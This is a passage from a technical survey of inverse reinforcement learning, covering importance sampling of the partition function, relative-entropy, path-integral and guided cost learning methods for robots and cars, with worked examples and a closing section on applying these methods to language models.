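| Aggressive | human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The three styles are easy to tell apart in the learned driving, although the learned tailgater drove 18 km/h slower than the human one. Two drivers could match on all of these summary statistics and still drive quite differently.

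The method needs derivatives of every feature, so it works poorly with features that change abruptly, such as whether the plate is touching the rack. It also requires deterministic dynamics. Sampling removes both restrictions, since a learner can compute the reward of a sampled trajectory without derivatives.

### Estimating Z from samples

Importance sampling estimates an integral by drawing samples from a distribution q that is easy to sample, called the proposal, and correcting for the fact that q favours some outcomes over others. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) turns Z into an average:

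Z = ∫ q(τ) × [exp(r(τ)) / q(τ)] dτ ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(r(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ)

The ratio wᵢ = exp(r(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ) is the weight of sample i. A trajectory that q produces too rarely gets a larger weight to compensate. The same weights give the feature averages that the gradient needs:

E[f(τ)] ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ f(τᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

When the reward changes, the learner can keep the same trajectories and recompute only the weights, so it no longer has to solve a forward problem after every update.

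In the two-move gripper example, suppose the proposal picks each of the four trajectories with probability ¼. The weight of left–left is then 4 × 7.39 = 29.6, that of left–right is 4, and the other two have 10.9 each. Their average is 13.83, the correct Z. But four random draws have a 32 per cent chance of missing left–left, which accounts for 53 per cent of Z. A learner with such a sample would assign left–left zero probability under the model and keep raising the reward for the second left move forever, just as if it had left out Z.

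### Relative entropy IRL

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used importance sampling to learn rewards without a model of the dynamics. They start from a baseline policy, which could be choosing actions uniformly at random, and let Q be the distribution of trajectories it produces. Among all distributions whose average features come within a small tolerance of the demonstrator's, they look for the P with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q. The solution is

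P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θᵀf(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(τ) exp(θᵀf(τ))

With deterministic dynamics and a uniform baseline, this model is the same as the maximum-entropy model. The tolerances come from a standard statistical bound on how far an average over a few demonstrations can be from the true average. In the gradient, they pull each weight towards zero by a constant amount.

The probability Q(τ) is a product of two parts. D(τ) collects the probabilities of the state transitions, which the learner does not know, and U(τ) collects the baseline policy's probabilities for the actions. The learner gathers its samples by running some policy π on the robot or in a simulator, so a trajectory turns up with probability D(τ)π(τ), where π(τ) is the product of that policy's action probabilities. In the importance weight the unknown part cancels:

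w(τ) = D(τ)U(τ) exp(θᵀf(τ)) / (D(τ)π(τ)) = [U(τ)/π(τ)] × exp(θᵀf(τ))

If the learner samples with the baseline policy itself, even the ratio U/π disappears. The learner never has to model friction or contact, although both affect the samples.

When the outcomes of actions are random, P still favours lucky outcomes, as the 2008 formula did.

Boularias and colleagues compared their sampling method with a maximum-entropy learner that first had to estimate the dynamics from samples. On a small racetrack with 5,100 states and five actions, both came close to the expert after ten demonstrations. The maximum-entropy learner had an advantage there because the researchers gave it a list of the possible next states, so it had to estimate only how often actions succeed. On a 50-by-50 grid where moves failed 30 per cent of the time, its model was too inaccurate to find the reward at the goal, and its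 average return was zero. The sampling method found a reward similar to the true one after ten random trajectories.

The continuous test was a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. The researchers recorded 17 human movements and used ten of them as demonstrations. The state contained the positions and velocities of the ball and cup, and each action was the acceleration of the cup. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, a policy trained in simulation on the learned reward caught the ball every time in all three runs. The comparison method, which runs reinforcement learning repeatedly, needed more samples.

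The task was easier than it sounds. One feature was whether the ball was in the cup, so the learner only had to discover that this feature mattered. The policy search also began from the other seven human movements, which the researchers had altered just enough to make the ball miss. The actions were accelerations, which have at most three components, so the action space had less than half as many dimensions as the arm's.

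### Path-integral IRL

The other approach of 2011 came from control theory, where a path integral is an average over all the paths that a noisy system might take. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl considered machines in which random noise enters through the motors. They assumed that λR⁻¹ = Σ, where R is the matrix of control costs, Σ is the covariance of the noise and λ is a constant. If one motor has twice the noise variance of another, the same effort must therefore have half the control cost. They justified this by arguing that a controller needs more authority over a noisy motor. Under this assumption, the best controller produces each trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(−S(τ)/λ), where S(τ) is the trajectory's total cost.

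They then replaced the integral over all paths with a sum over K stored trajectories:

P(τ) ≈ exp(−S(τ)/λ) / Σₖ exp(−S(τₖ)/λ)

The stored set includes the demonstrations, which prevents the runaway in the gripper example. The learner adjusts the cost until the demonstration is the most probable trajectory in the set. After each fit, it finds the best trajectory under the current cost and adds it to the set, so that the next fit can correct a cost that is too low for some other path. This reintroduces a forward problem in each round, although the learner needs only one good trajectory, not a complete policy.

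Aghasadeghi and Bretl tested the idea on a point moving in a plane, using one demonstration and 50 samples produced by disturbing that demonstration. The learner had to find six weights and already knew the penalties for effort and for missing the target. Its estimates improved from round to round, but the results were preliminary and included no comparison with other methods.

In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) applied a path-integral method to robot arms. They used it to learn how an arm should choose among the many joint positions that put its hand in the same place, and to learn cost functions for planning grasping motions. The method penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the feature weights, which sets many of them to zero, so the learner can start with a long list of features and keep only the useful ones. They found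 that the method outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

The algorithm samples smooth variations on each demonstration. It draws them from a Gaussian centred on the demonstration with covariance R⁻¹, where R here measures how sharply a trajectory accelerates, so gentle bends are common and jitter is rare. Adding independent noise at every step would be nearly useless. If a hand's position changes 20 times a second and each point moves at random by about one centimetre, the typical acceleration is about 9.8 metres per second squared, as in free fall. All such trajectories would score badly under any sensible cost function, so the learner would learn only that people move smoothly. *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (2016), a later application to human reaching, found that this approach takes fewer samples than other methods.

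Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2015), in *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, used the same algorithm to predict how a person will reach for something beside a co-worker. Their model of the torso and right arm had 23 degrees of freedom. They recorded one pair of people placing coloured balls on pegs, and they discarded any sampled motion that caused a collision. A cost function learned from seven recorded reaches predicted new ones better than their baselines did. Most of the features were distances between parts of the two bodies, so the learner had to find at most a few dozen weights. The researchers call for a larger study.

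### Leaving out the weights

The path-integral sum contains exp(−S) but does not divide by the proposal density. This biases the estimate of θ when the samples cluster around the demonstration. In the one-action example, the learner could use this sum with a very large number of samples from a Gaussian centred on the demonstrated action, 1.2. With a standard deviation of 1, the best θ is 12.0, close to the correct 12.5. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 7.7, and as the standard deviation shrinks further, it approaches 6.25, half the correct value.

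This happens because the unweighted sum describes a demonstrator whose actions have probability proportional to q(τ) exp(r(τ)). The proposal q already accounts for much of the demonstrator's closeness to 1.2, so the learned reward only has to account for the rest. Scaling every weight by the same factor would do little harm, since it would not change which trajectory is best. But with several features, the error can differ between them, and the learned trade-offs can then depend on how the engineer chose the samples. Arora and Doshi conclude in their survey that path-integral methods scale well but are sensitive to the choice of samples.

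In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) argue that local samples have another weakness, because variations on a demonstration may include no informative mistakes. In their test, a point had to reach a target while avoiding one, four or five obstacles. They gave two path-integral-style learners 20 noisy copies of the demonstration. One learner failed to find a cost that avoided the obstacles. With four obstacles, the other weighted avoidance so heavily that a point starting behind the obstacles never reached the target.

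Mehrdad and colleagues use no random samples in their own learner. In each round, it computes the best trajectory under the current cost, compares it with the demonstration, and accepts a change to the weights only if the next trajectory is closer to the demonstration. It converged in six rounds with one obstacle and in two rounds with four or five obstacles. In these tests the learner kept only the latest trajectory, so it barely estimated Z, and the likelihood was the logistic function of a single cost difference. The Bradley–Terry model applies the same formula to a choice between two clips. The tests favoured the approach because the demonstrations came from the same optimiser that the learner used.

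### Why a fixed proposal fails in many dimensions

Restoring the weights removes the bias, but in high dimensions it can make the estimate useless. Suppose that the target is a standard normal distribution in n dimensions, and the proposal is also normal, with the same centre and a variance of 2 in each direction. Its standard deviation is only 41 per cent too large, which is a better match than a robot engineer could expect. The weight of a sample is the ratio of the two densities, and the average weight is 1. In one dimension, the mean squared weight is

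∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx = 2/√3 ≈ 1.155

where p is the target density. The dimensions are independent, so in n dimensions the result is (2/√3)ⁿ. If the mean squared weight is m, the typical relative error of an estimate from N samples is √((m − 1)/N). For the arm, this gives:

| Duration of the motion | Dimensions n | Mean squared weight | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time step | 7 | 2.7 | 170 |
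| Half a second | 70 | 24,000 | 2.4 million |
| Five seconds | 700 | 5 × 10⁴³ | 5 × 10⁴⁵ |

This happens because, in 700 dimensions, nearly all of the target's probability lies about 26 from the centre, while nearly all samples from the proposal land at about 37, and neither distance varies by much more than 1. A typical sample therefore has a weight of around 10⁻⁴⁷. The average weight is 1 only because of samples so rare that nobody will ever draw one. The error might go unnoticed, because the learner's estimates of log Z could look fairly steady while being far too low.

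A narrow proposal is no safer. If its variance is at most half the target's, the mean squared weight is infinite even in one dimension, because the proposal almost never reaches the target's tails. Samples that stay very close to a demonstration can have this problem.

The ideal proposal is the model's own distribution, exp(r(τ))/Z. Every weight is then equal, so a single sample gives Z exactly. But sampling from it requires the optimal soft policy, which is the solution to the forward problem. The ideal proposal also changes with the reward, so a fixed proposal that fits well at the start of learning may fit badly by the end. Guided cost learning addressed this in 2016 by training the proposal along with the reward.

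In real movements, some of the 700 directions matter more than others, although the calculation treats them all equally. Smooth sampling puts most of the variation into a few slow bends. Aghasadeghi and Bretl went further and described each motion by the sizes of ten basis functions, so adding time steps made sampling hardly any harder. This helps explain why 50 samples could be enough for their problem. The drawback is that the samples never include motions outside this small family, such as a sudden correction when the plate catches on the rack.

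### Fitting the value function instead

Another option is to keep the backward recursion and approximate the soft value function, which Huang, Farahmand and colleagues did by regression in *Approximate MaxEnt Inverse Optimal Control and Its Application for Mental Simulation* (2015). They collect examples of states, actions and next states and use them, working back from the last step, to fit a smooth function that predicts Q(s, a). They then run the resulting policy forwards to generate trajectories for estimating the feature averages. Because these trajectories come from the model's own approximate policy, they need no importance weights, and with N trajectories the sampling error shrinks as 1/√N in any number of dimensions.

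High dimensionality instead makes the regression difficult. For a function with k derivatives in D dimensions, the best possible error from m examples shrinks as m^(−k/(2k+D)). With k = 2 and the arm's 14 state dimensions, the exponent is −1/9, so halving the error takes 512 times as much data. Real data often have much simpler structure than this worst case.

Huang and colleagues predicted how one person in a video would react to another, for example by returning a hug. The state was an 819-number description of the image. Their method assigned much higher probability to the real reactions than did a learner that grouped the poses into 100 clusters. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, fell from 766 to 213 for handshakes and from 690 to 239 for hugs. The single most likely prediction improved less, and for hugs and pushes the clustered learner's was slightly closer to the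 real images. The method sums over a finite set of actions, so it handles continuous states but not continuous torques.

### Better samples for cars

Researchers kept using fixed samples where they knew enough about the task to choose good ones. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, generated theirs with a motion planner for cars. The planner finds collision-free paths, smooths them so that a car can follow them, and assigns each a range of plausible speeds. At a junction, it generates some trajectories in which the car yields and others in which it goes first. Random variations on one demonstration might never include both. The learner generates the set once, then resamples it so that each region of feature space contains roughly the same number of trajectories, instead of using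 importance weights.

The average distance between predicted and real positions was 0.21 metres on recordings of real drivers crossing a roundabout, with 80 trajectories for training and 33 for testing. Levine and Koltun's Laplace method averaged 0.23 metres. When cars had to merge with other traffic, the average was 0.066 metres, against 0.14 for the Laplace method. Training took five or six minutes, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for the Laplace method. A learner that solved for the best trajectory after every update took 30 hours on the first task and 21 on the second.

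Wu and colleagues also found that noisy data or badly chosen features could cause numerical problems in the Laplace method's Hessian. They report a much higher likelihood for their own method, but they calculated every method's likelihood on trajectories from their own planner, which may have favored their method. Their sampler relies on lanes, speed limits and the way cars steer, and they left robot arms to future work.

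### Sampling a short way ahead

A learner can also reduce the number of dimensions by sampling only the next few steps. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrow this idea from receding-horizon control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, takes one step and plans again. At each step, their learner

1. draws many sequences of the next K actions from a Gaussian around its current plan;
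2. simulates them and gives each an importance weight that depends on its cost and on the current plan;
3. updates the cost by comparing the weighted sequences with the demonstrations over the same K steps;
4. makes the weighted average of the sequences its new plan and carries out the first action.

The centre of the proposal therefore moves with the robot and the learned cost, but its width stays fixed. In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot takes 1,000 steps with three action variables each, so a whole run has 3,000 numbers. With K = 20, the learner samples only 60 at a time. In the normal-distribution example, sampling 60 numbers instead of 3,000 reduces the mean squared weight from about 10¹⁸⁷ to about 5,600.

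Looking too few steps ahead lowers the final score. With K = 5, the Hopper score rose quickly but levelled off at about 1,100, compared with the expert's 3,222. With K = 20, it reached 3,072 and passed 3,000 in fewer than a million simulation steps. With K = 100, it reached 3,083 but needed more than ten million simulation steps to pass 3,000.

Xu and colleagues also prove that small errors accumulate at most in proportion to the task's length, T. If the divergence between the expert's next K actions and the learner's is below ε at every step, the distributions of states they visit differ by less than T√(ε/2), on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The guarantee is weak for long tasks. When T is 1,000, the bound is below 1 only if ε is less than two millionths.

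The method performed well in experiments. On a simulated four-legged ant with 111 state variables and eight action variables, it earned 86 per cent of the expert's reward, against 87 per cent for f-IRL, then one of the strongest competing methods. When the researchers added heavy noise to the demonstrator's controls, the method earned 91 per cent of the noisy expert's reward and f-IRL earned 78 per cent. The learned cost transferred less well. A policy trained for the noisy ant using a cost learned without noise earned only 15 per cent of the original expert's reward, though f-IRL's equivalent earned 8 per cent.

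Xu and colleagues warn that optimising locally may tie the learned cost to the planner that produced it. Their learner also has to reset the simulator to the robot's current state before it tries each sequence, and a physical robot cannot be reset this way after it has, for example, knocked over a plate.

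## 2016: guided cost learning trains its own sampler

A fixed proposal fails in many dimensions because it almost never produces the low-cost trajectories that make up most of Z. Reinforcement learning is designed to find such trajectories, so Finn and colleagues let the robot practise the task while it was still learning the cost, and used the practice runs as samples. They called the method guided cost learning because the practice guides the sampling towards these trajectories.

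### The ideal sampler is a policy

The ideal proposal is the maximum-entropy model itself, which in terms of cost is p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z. To approach it, the learner trains its sampler q to minimise

E[c(τ)] + E[log q(τ)], with τ drawn from q

which is the average cost minus the entropy. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, explain why this works. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the model is E[log q(τ) − log p(τ)], and substituting the model for p gives

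D(q‖p) = E[log q(τ)] + E[c(τ)] + log Z

Since log Z does not depend on q, the sampler that minimises cost minus entropy also minimises the divergence between q and the model, which is zero when the two are equal. Without the entropy term, the best sampler would produce only the lowest-cost trajectory, and its samples would provide no information about the rest of Z.

Guided cost learning improves the sampler a little after each change to the cost function and uses importance weights to correct for the remaining mismatch between the two. Fully training the sampler each time would mean solving the forward problem after every change, as the exact method does. Rawat and Rust call these partial updates "lazy policy optimization" and list them with importance weights and neural-network costs as the three innovations that brought maximum-entropy IRL to high-dimensional control.

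### One update of the cost

With N demonstrations τᵢ and M samples τⱼ, the loss is the negative log-likelihood with an estimate in place of Z:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(τᵢ) + log[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ)]

Writing wⱼ for exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ), its gradient is

∇L = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇c(τᵢ) − Σⱼ wⱼ ∇c(τⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

The learner steps against this gradient, which makes the demonstrations cheaper relative to the samples. Samples with large weights have the most influence.

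Suppose the cost of a run is θ times the final distance in centimetres between the plate and its slot, and θ is currently 1. The demonstrations end 0.5 cm from the slot on average. The robot has made three practice runs, which ended 1, 2 and 4 cm away and had densities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under its controller.

| Cost | exp(−c) | Density q | Weight w | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
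| 1 | 0.368 | 0.5 | 0.736 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.3 | 0.451 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.07 |

The weighted average distance of the practice runs is 1.57 cm, so the gradient is 0.5 − 1.57 = −1.07. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises to about 1.11. This raises the cost of the average demonstration by only 0.05, and the costs of the three practice runs by 0.11, 0.21 and 0.43. The loss falls from −0.35 to −0.46. The controller then practises under the steeper cost and should make fewer runs that end 4 cm away. If the controller's densities ever became proportional to exp(−c), each of the three runs would have a third of the weight.

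### Old runs and demonstrations as samples

The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. run the current controller on the robot a few times;
2. add these runs to all the earlier ones;
3. update the cost on small random batches of demonstrations and samples;
4. improve the controller by one limited step under the new cost, using the latest runs.

The robot needs the runs in step 1 to improve its controller anyway, so estimating Z requires no extra ones.

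Keeping old runs saves robot time but complicates the weights, because different controllers produced them. Suppose an early controller gave a run a density of 0.5 and the latest gives it 0.02. Dividing by 0.02 would multiply the run's weight by 50 merely because the controller has moved on. Finn and colleagues instead divide by the average density under all k controllers so far:

zⱼ = 1 / [(1/k) Σ q_κ(τⱼ)], where κ runs from 1 to k

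With these two controllers, the average is 0.26 and the factor is 3.8. The average always includes the controller that produced the run, so it cannot be extremely small unless the run was improbable under that controller.

The learner also adds the demonstrations to the samples. When Finn and colleagues left them out of small batches, the loss frequently fell without limit. In the plate example, a flexible network could add 100 points to the cost of each practice run without changing the cost of the demonstrations. The estimate of log Z and the loss would both fall by 100, and the network could do the same again. Adding a demonstration with cost c and factor z to the M samples keeps the estimate of Z at or above z exp(−c)/M. For a single demonstration, the loss is then at least c + log(z/M) − c = log(z/M), a bound the network cannot change.

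Nobody knows the density with which a person produces a given motion, so the factor z for a demonstration has to be estimated. Finn and colleagues fit one Gaussian to all the demonstrated trajectories and use its density instead.

### The controller

For the sampler, Finn and colleagues adapted a method from Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, which learns a task from a known cost without a model of the robot. The controller is linear-Gaussian and varies with time. At step t it draws the torques from a normal distribution:

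aₜ ~ N(Kₜsₜ + kₜ, Cₜ)

The vector kₜ sets the basic torques at step t, the matrix Kₜ corrects them according to the robot's state, and the covariance Cₜ determines how much they vary at random. In the dish task, Kₜ has 7 × 32 = 224 entries, so the matrices for 100 steps have 22,400 entries in total.

To improve the controller, the learner fits a separate linear model of the dynamics to each time step of the recent runs and approximates the cost along those runs with a quadratic. One backward recursion solves the resulting linear-quadratic problem. Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, give the solution that minimises cost minus entropy. The controller's covariance Cₜ is the inverse of the Q-function's curvature with respect to the torques, so the controller varies its torques more where errors add less to the cost. The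 cart that moved halfway to its target followed the same rule, with a curvature of 4 and a variance of 1/4.

A separate regression for each step of the dish task would have 32 state variables and seven torques as inputs, so it would need about 40 runs to determine its coefficients. The simulated experiments used five runs per update. To make the method practical on a real arm, Levine and colleagues fit a rough model, a mixture of several Gaussians, to all the time steps together and use the few new runs to adjust it. A mixture suits an arm that touches things because the dynamics are roughly linear both before and after contact, but change when contact occurs.

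The method also limits how far the new controller may depart from the old one, D(q_new‖q_old) ≤ ε, because the linear models are accurate only near the recent runs. Levine and colleagues enforce this limit by replacing the cost with c/η − log q_old(a | s), which penalises torques that the old controller would rarely have chosen. The same backward recursion then computes the new controller, and trying three to five values of η is enough. In guided cost learning, the limit also keeps the controller from quickly adapting to errors in an early version of the cost.

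A controller of this kind produces one cluster of similar trajectories. If a rack has two equally good slots, the model's distribution has two peaks, and the controller will normally cover only one of them. The estimate of Z then omits the other slot unless earlier runs or the demonstrations include it. Guided cost learning shares this limitation with the Laplace approximation, although it can sample much further from the demonstrations.

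### A flexible cost and two restraints

Earlier sampling methods learned weights for features that an engineer had chosen. Finn and colleagues let a neural network compute the features y from the robot's state and defined the cost of a step as

c(s, a) = ‖Ay + b‖² + w‖a‖²

The learner adjusts A, b and the network, while the penalty w on large torques stays fixed. The network initially copies its input, so the first cost is a plain quadratic, and training changes it only as much as needed to fit the data. This initialisation helped the learned cost generalise better.

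A network with thousands of adjustable numbers can separate twenty demonstrations from the practice runs in many useless ways, so Finn and colleagues add two penalties. Writing cₜ for the cost of the state at step t, one of them is

Σₜ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²

which is zero when the cost changes at a constant rate. A run with costs 9, 7, 5, 3 has no penalty, and one with costs 9, 3, 8, 2 has a penalty of 242. Smooth changes give a controller a slope to follow, whereas a jagged cost can trap it.

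The other penalty encourages the cost to fall steadily along each demonstration, assuming that a person placing a plate gets closer to the goal at every moment. The published formula is Σₜ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]², which penalises only rises greater than 1. Enforcing a steady fall would require +1 instead of −1, so the sign is probably a misprint.

In simulation, the arm never got a peg into its hole without the smoothness penalty, and the steady-fall penalty improved results in three of four settings. But the penalties also limit the method, because steady progress makes sense for reaching a goal but not for running, where the same states recur with every stride. Fu and colleagues later cited this "domain-specific regularization" as a drawback of guided cost learning.

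### A test with a known answer

To check that the algorithm recovers the right distribution, Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations of a point mass moving to the origin. They drew the demonstrations from four known Gaussian distributions, one for each starting position, and measured the divergence between those distributions and the learner's trajectories.

The divergence summed over 100 time steps was 230.66 with the true densities of the demonstrations and 272.71 with densities estimated from the fitted Gaussian, so estimating the densities made the match only a little worse. Finn and colleagues describe the result as very close to the truth, but the match is not exact. The lower divergence averages 2.3 per step, which is the divergence between two one-dimensional Gaussians of equal width whose centres are 2.1 standard deviations apart.

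Leaving out either of the main components, the importance weights or the entropy term, did more harm. Without importance weights, the learner found roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated its variance. This agrees with the one-action example, where dropping the weights could halve the estimate of θ, which doubles the variance of the modelled action. Without the entropy term, the average path was also about right, but the variance was zero because the controller had settled on a single path. Neither fault would show in a robot that only has to reach the origin, but both are serious in a method meant to recover a cost, because the spread of the demonstrations indicates how much each deviation matters.

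### Simulated tasks

The three simulated tasks, in increasing order of difficulty, were steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-jointed planar arm, and inserting a peg into a 10 cm deep hole with a seven-jointed arm. The peg task had 26 state variables and involved contact with the table. The demonstrations came from controllers that Finn and colleagues had trained on a hand-written cost, and the learners received raw states with no engineered features.

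The paper compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and the path-integral method of Kalakrishnan and colleagues, both extended to use the same neural-network costs. These two methods used fixed samples, drawn either from random motion around the starting state or from a controller fitted to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning could generally learn harder tasks than either. Giving the other methods more samples usually did not help, because the new samples came from the same unsuitable distribution. This fits the earlier calculation for 700 dimensions.

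### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL on the PR2. Relative entropy IRL had been the better of the two competing methods in simulation. In the dish task, the robot learned to place a plate at a position between the nine demonstrated ones on a 43 cm rack. It succeeded if it put the plate in the correct slot without breaking it.

In the pouring task, the robot had to carry a cup upright to a second cup and then tip it. A network trained on 3,000 camera images from the demonstrations reduced each image to a few feature points. The learner had to discover that these points mattered, since the state had no variable for the second cup's position. Finn and colleagues put 15 almonds in the first cup and measured the percentage that ended up in the second, averaged over two positions of the target.

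| Method | Dish | Pouring |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy IRL, neural-network cost | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, controller trained along with the cost | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the finished cost | 100% | 34% |
| Guided cost learning, affine cost | not tested | 0% |

Learning the cost function for the dish task took 90 practice runs of five seconds each, or seven and a half minutes of motion. Pouring took 75 runs for one cup position and 130 for the other, while relative entropy IRL used 150 for each.

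The affine cost replaces the learned features y with the robot's state, so it is quadratic in the state. The cup angle that minimizes such a cost is a linear function of the cup's position. The robot could therefore learn to tilt the cup gradually as it approached the target, but not to hold it upright all the way and then turn it over. Pouring required the neural network, so the zero is not evidence against the sampler.

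### Why the learned pouring cost scored 34 per cent

For the 34 per cent result, Finn and colleagues held the cost fixed and trained a controller on it for new cup positions. The cups in the demonstrations had all stood within a 28 by 13 cm rectangle, so the cost failed after fairly small changes to the scene.

This can happen because the loss compares demonstrations with practice runs, which concentrate wherever the current controller goes. Elsewhere, the network's output is a largely arbitrary result of its architecture. Suppose the finished cost assigns 2 points to tipping the cup above the target and, by accident, 1 point to tipping it beside the target. A new controller that finds the lower-cost option will pour the almonds onto the table, and more practice will make it do so more reliably. If the cost were still being trained, the first spill would enter the samples with a large weight,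 and the next update would raise the cost of spilling. A cost that works while it is being updated may therefore depend on these continual corrections.

Finn and colleagues offer the related explanation that practice on a new cup position shows the learner which features of a motion separate success from failure there, so the cost learned in the loop had information that the reused cost lacked. On either account, the cost described good pouring only near the behaviour that the learner had sampled. The dish cost carried over to new plate positions, perhaps because its input was the gripper's position relative to the target, so moving the target changed that input little. For the pouring cost, the target's position had to be inferred from camera features.

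### Keeping the policy and discarding the cost

Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their costs for complex skills tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, but argue that the user can keep the controller and discard the cost. The controller trained alongside the cost poured well, and no earlier sampling method had found a good global cost for these tasks either.

That is a fair defence of the method as a way to teach a robot a skill, because the controller practised on the real arm and so had experience that a policy copied from recordings would lack. It is a much weaker defence of reward learning, because the usual reason to infer a reward is that it still works after changes that make a policy useless. A robot that discards its learned cost has to go back to the demonstrations and make another 75 to 130 practice runs each time someone moves the cup. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues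 (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, consider the same reply for rewards learned from comparisons. They argue that a method whose reward is thrown away learns a policy, and that the reward is only a helpful bias during training.

McKinney and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They learned rewards for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from artificial preferences based on the true reward, then froze each reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. When they trained the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but the new policies ran worse. With eight million training steps in total, nearly all the clips showed good running, while with one million they ranged from bad to good. The researchers suspect that the reward learned from good running gave poor guidance to new policies, which run badly at first.

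Guided cost learning has a similar conflict. A sampler that produces only low-cost trajectories is ideal for estimating Z but leaves the learned cost almost untested on other trajectories. Keeping the runs of early, poor controllers helps, but the pouring result shows that this is not always enough.

Frozen rewards sometimes work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human preferences to correct a flawed hand-written reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. In the blood-sugar task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair, so a reward that is good enough for a certain amount of optimisation can evidently fail under more.

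Finn and colleagues proposed training on successive new instances of a task until the cost function was accurate everywhere that mattered. This would address the cause of the inaccuracy but require more robot time.

### Learning from one demonstration at a time

Guided cost learning needs a batch of samples for each update because its loss contains the logarithm of a sum. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to infer an opponent's goals while watching it move, so they replaced this term with a simpler upper bound. If every importance weight lies between two positive constants, the log of the average weight is at most the average of the log weights plus a constant. Since log w is −c(τ) − log q(τ), and q stays fixed during an update of the cost, all that remains to minimise is

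(1/N) Σᵢ [c(demonstration i) − c(sample i)]

Each demonstration now needs only one sample, with no importance weights. In the plate example, the run that ended 4 cm away would count for a third of the average instead of 7 per cent. The gradient is biased unless the sampler matches the model perfectly, in which case all the weights would be equal and the gradient would be the same as in guided cost learning.

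The bound does little to justify this, so the case for the method rests on its experiments. If total costs can range over 100 points, the constant is at least 98.6, so the bound may have to fall by almost 99 points before it guarantees any fall in the original loss.

After each demonstration, the learner changes the parameters by

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − Pᵢ [∇c(demonstration i) − ∇c(sample i)]

The matrix Pᵢ sets the step size in each direction. It accumulates second derivatives of the cost from one update to the next, much as a Kalman filter updates its uncertainty estimate after each measurement. The sampler is a short-range planner like the one in receding-horizon IRL. Unlike the PR2's controller, it needs a simulator.

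Ghanem and colleagues gave each method one expert trajectory, without the expert's actions, and repeated the experiments 12 times. With the expert's score set to 1, recursive deep IRL averaged 0.50 on HalfCheetah and 0.80 on the one-legged Hopper, while guided cost learning averaged −0.23 and 0.69. On a simulated radar chasing a target, recursive deep IRL scored 925 and guided cost learning scored 423. These averages include every training episode, so a method that learns quickly scores well even if a slower one eventually catches up. The HalfCheetah scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.59 for recursive deep IRL and 1.27 for guided cost learning.

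Ghanem and colleagues gave every algorithm their own planner as its sampler, so the comparison is not quite with the 2016 method. The scores also come from planners that took part in the learning, so they don't show whether a new policy could use the finished cost. Network size is another limit, because P has one entry for every pair of parameters. The networks tested had two layers of 16 units, whereas the peg-insertion cost has 16,000 parameters and would need a P with 256 million entries. Ghanem and colleagues suggest standard approximations for larger networks but have not yet tried them.

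### Sampling from a language model

A language model that solves a mathematics problem also produces a trajectory. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the dynamics append that token to the text. Although the actions are discrete, computing Z exactly is as infeasible as it is for a robot arm, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 3,000 tokens.

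*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies guided cost learning to language models. It trains a reward model that scores every token and uses the language model under training as the sampler. The language model assigns an exact probability π(τ) to each text τ it generates, so the importance weight exp(r(τ))/π(τ) is easy to compute. The gradient has the same form as in guided cost learning.

Two papers from 2025 had already extended IRL to reasoning in language models when Wu and colleagues presented their work as the first to do so. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a step-by-step reward to separate expert solutions from the model's own. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) alternates between reward and policy updates, using the partly trained policy in place of the optimal one.

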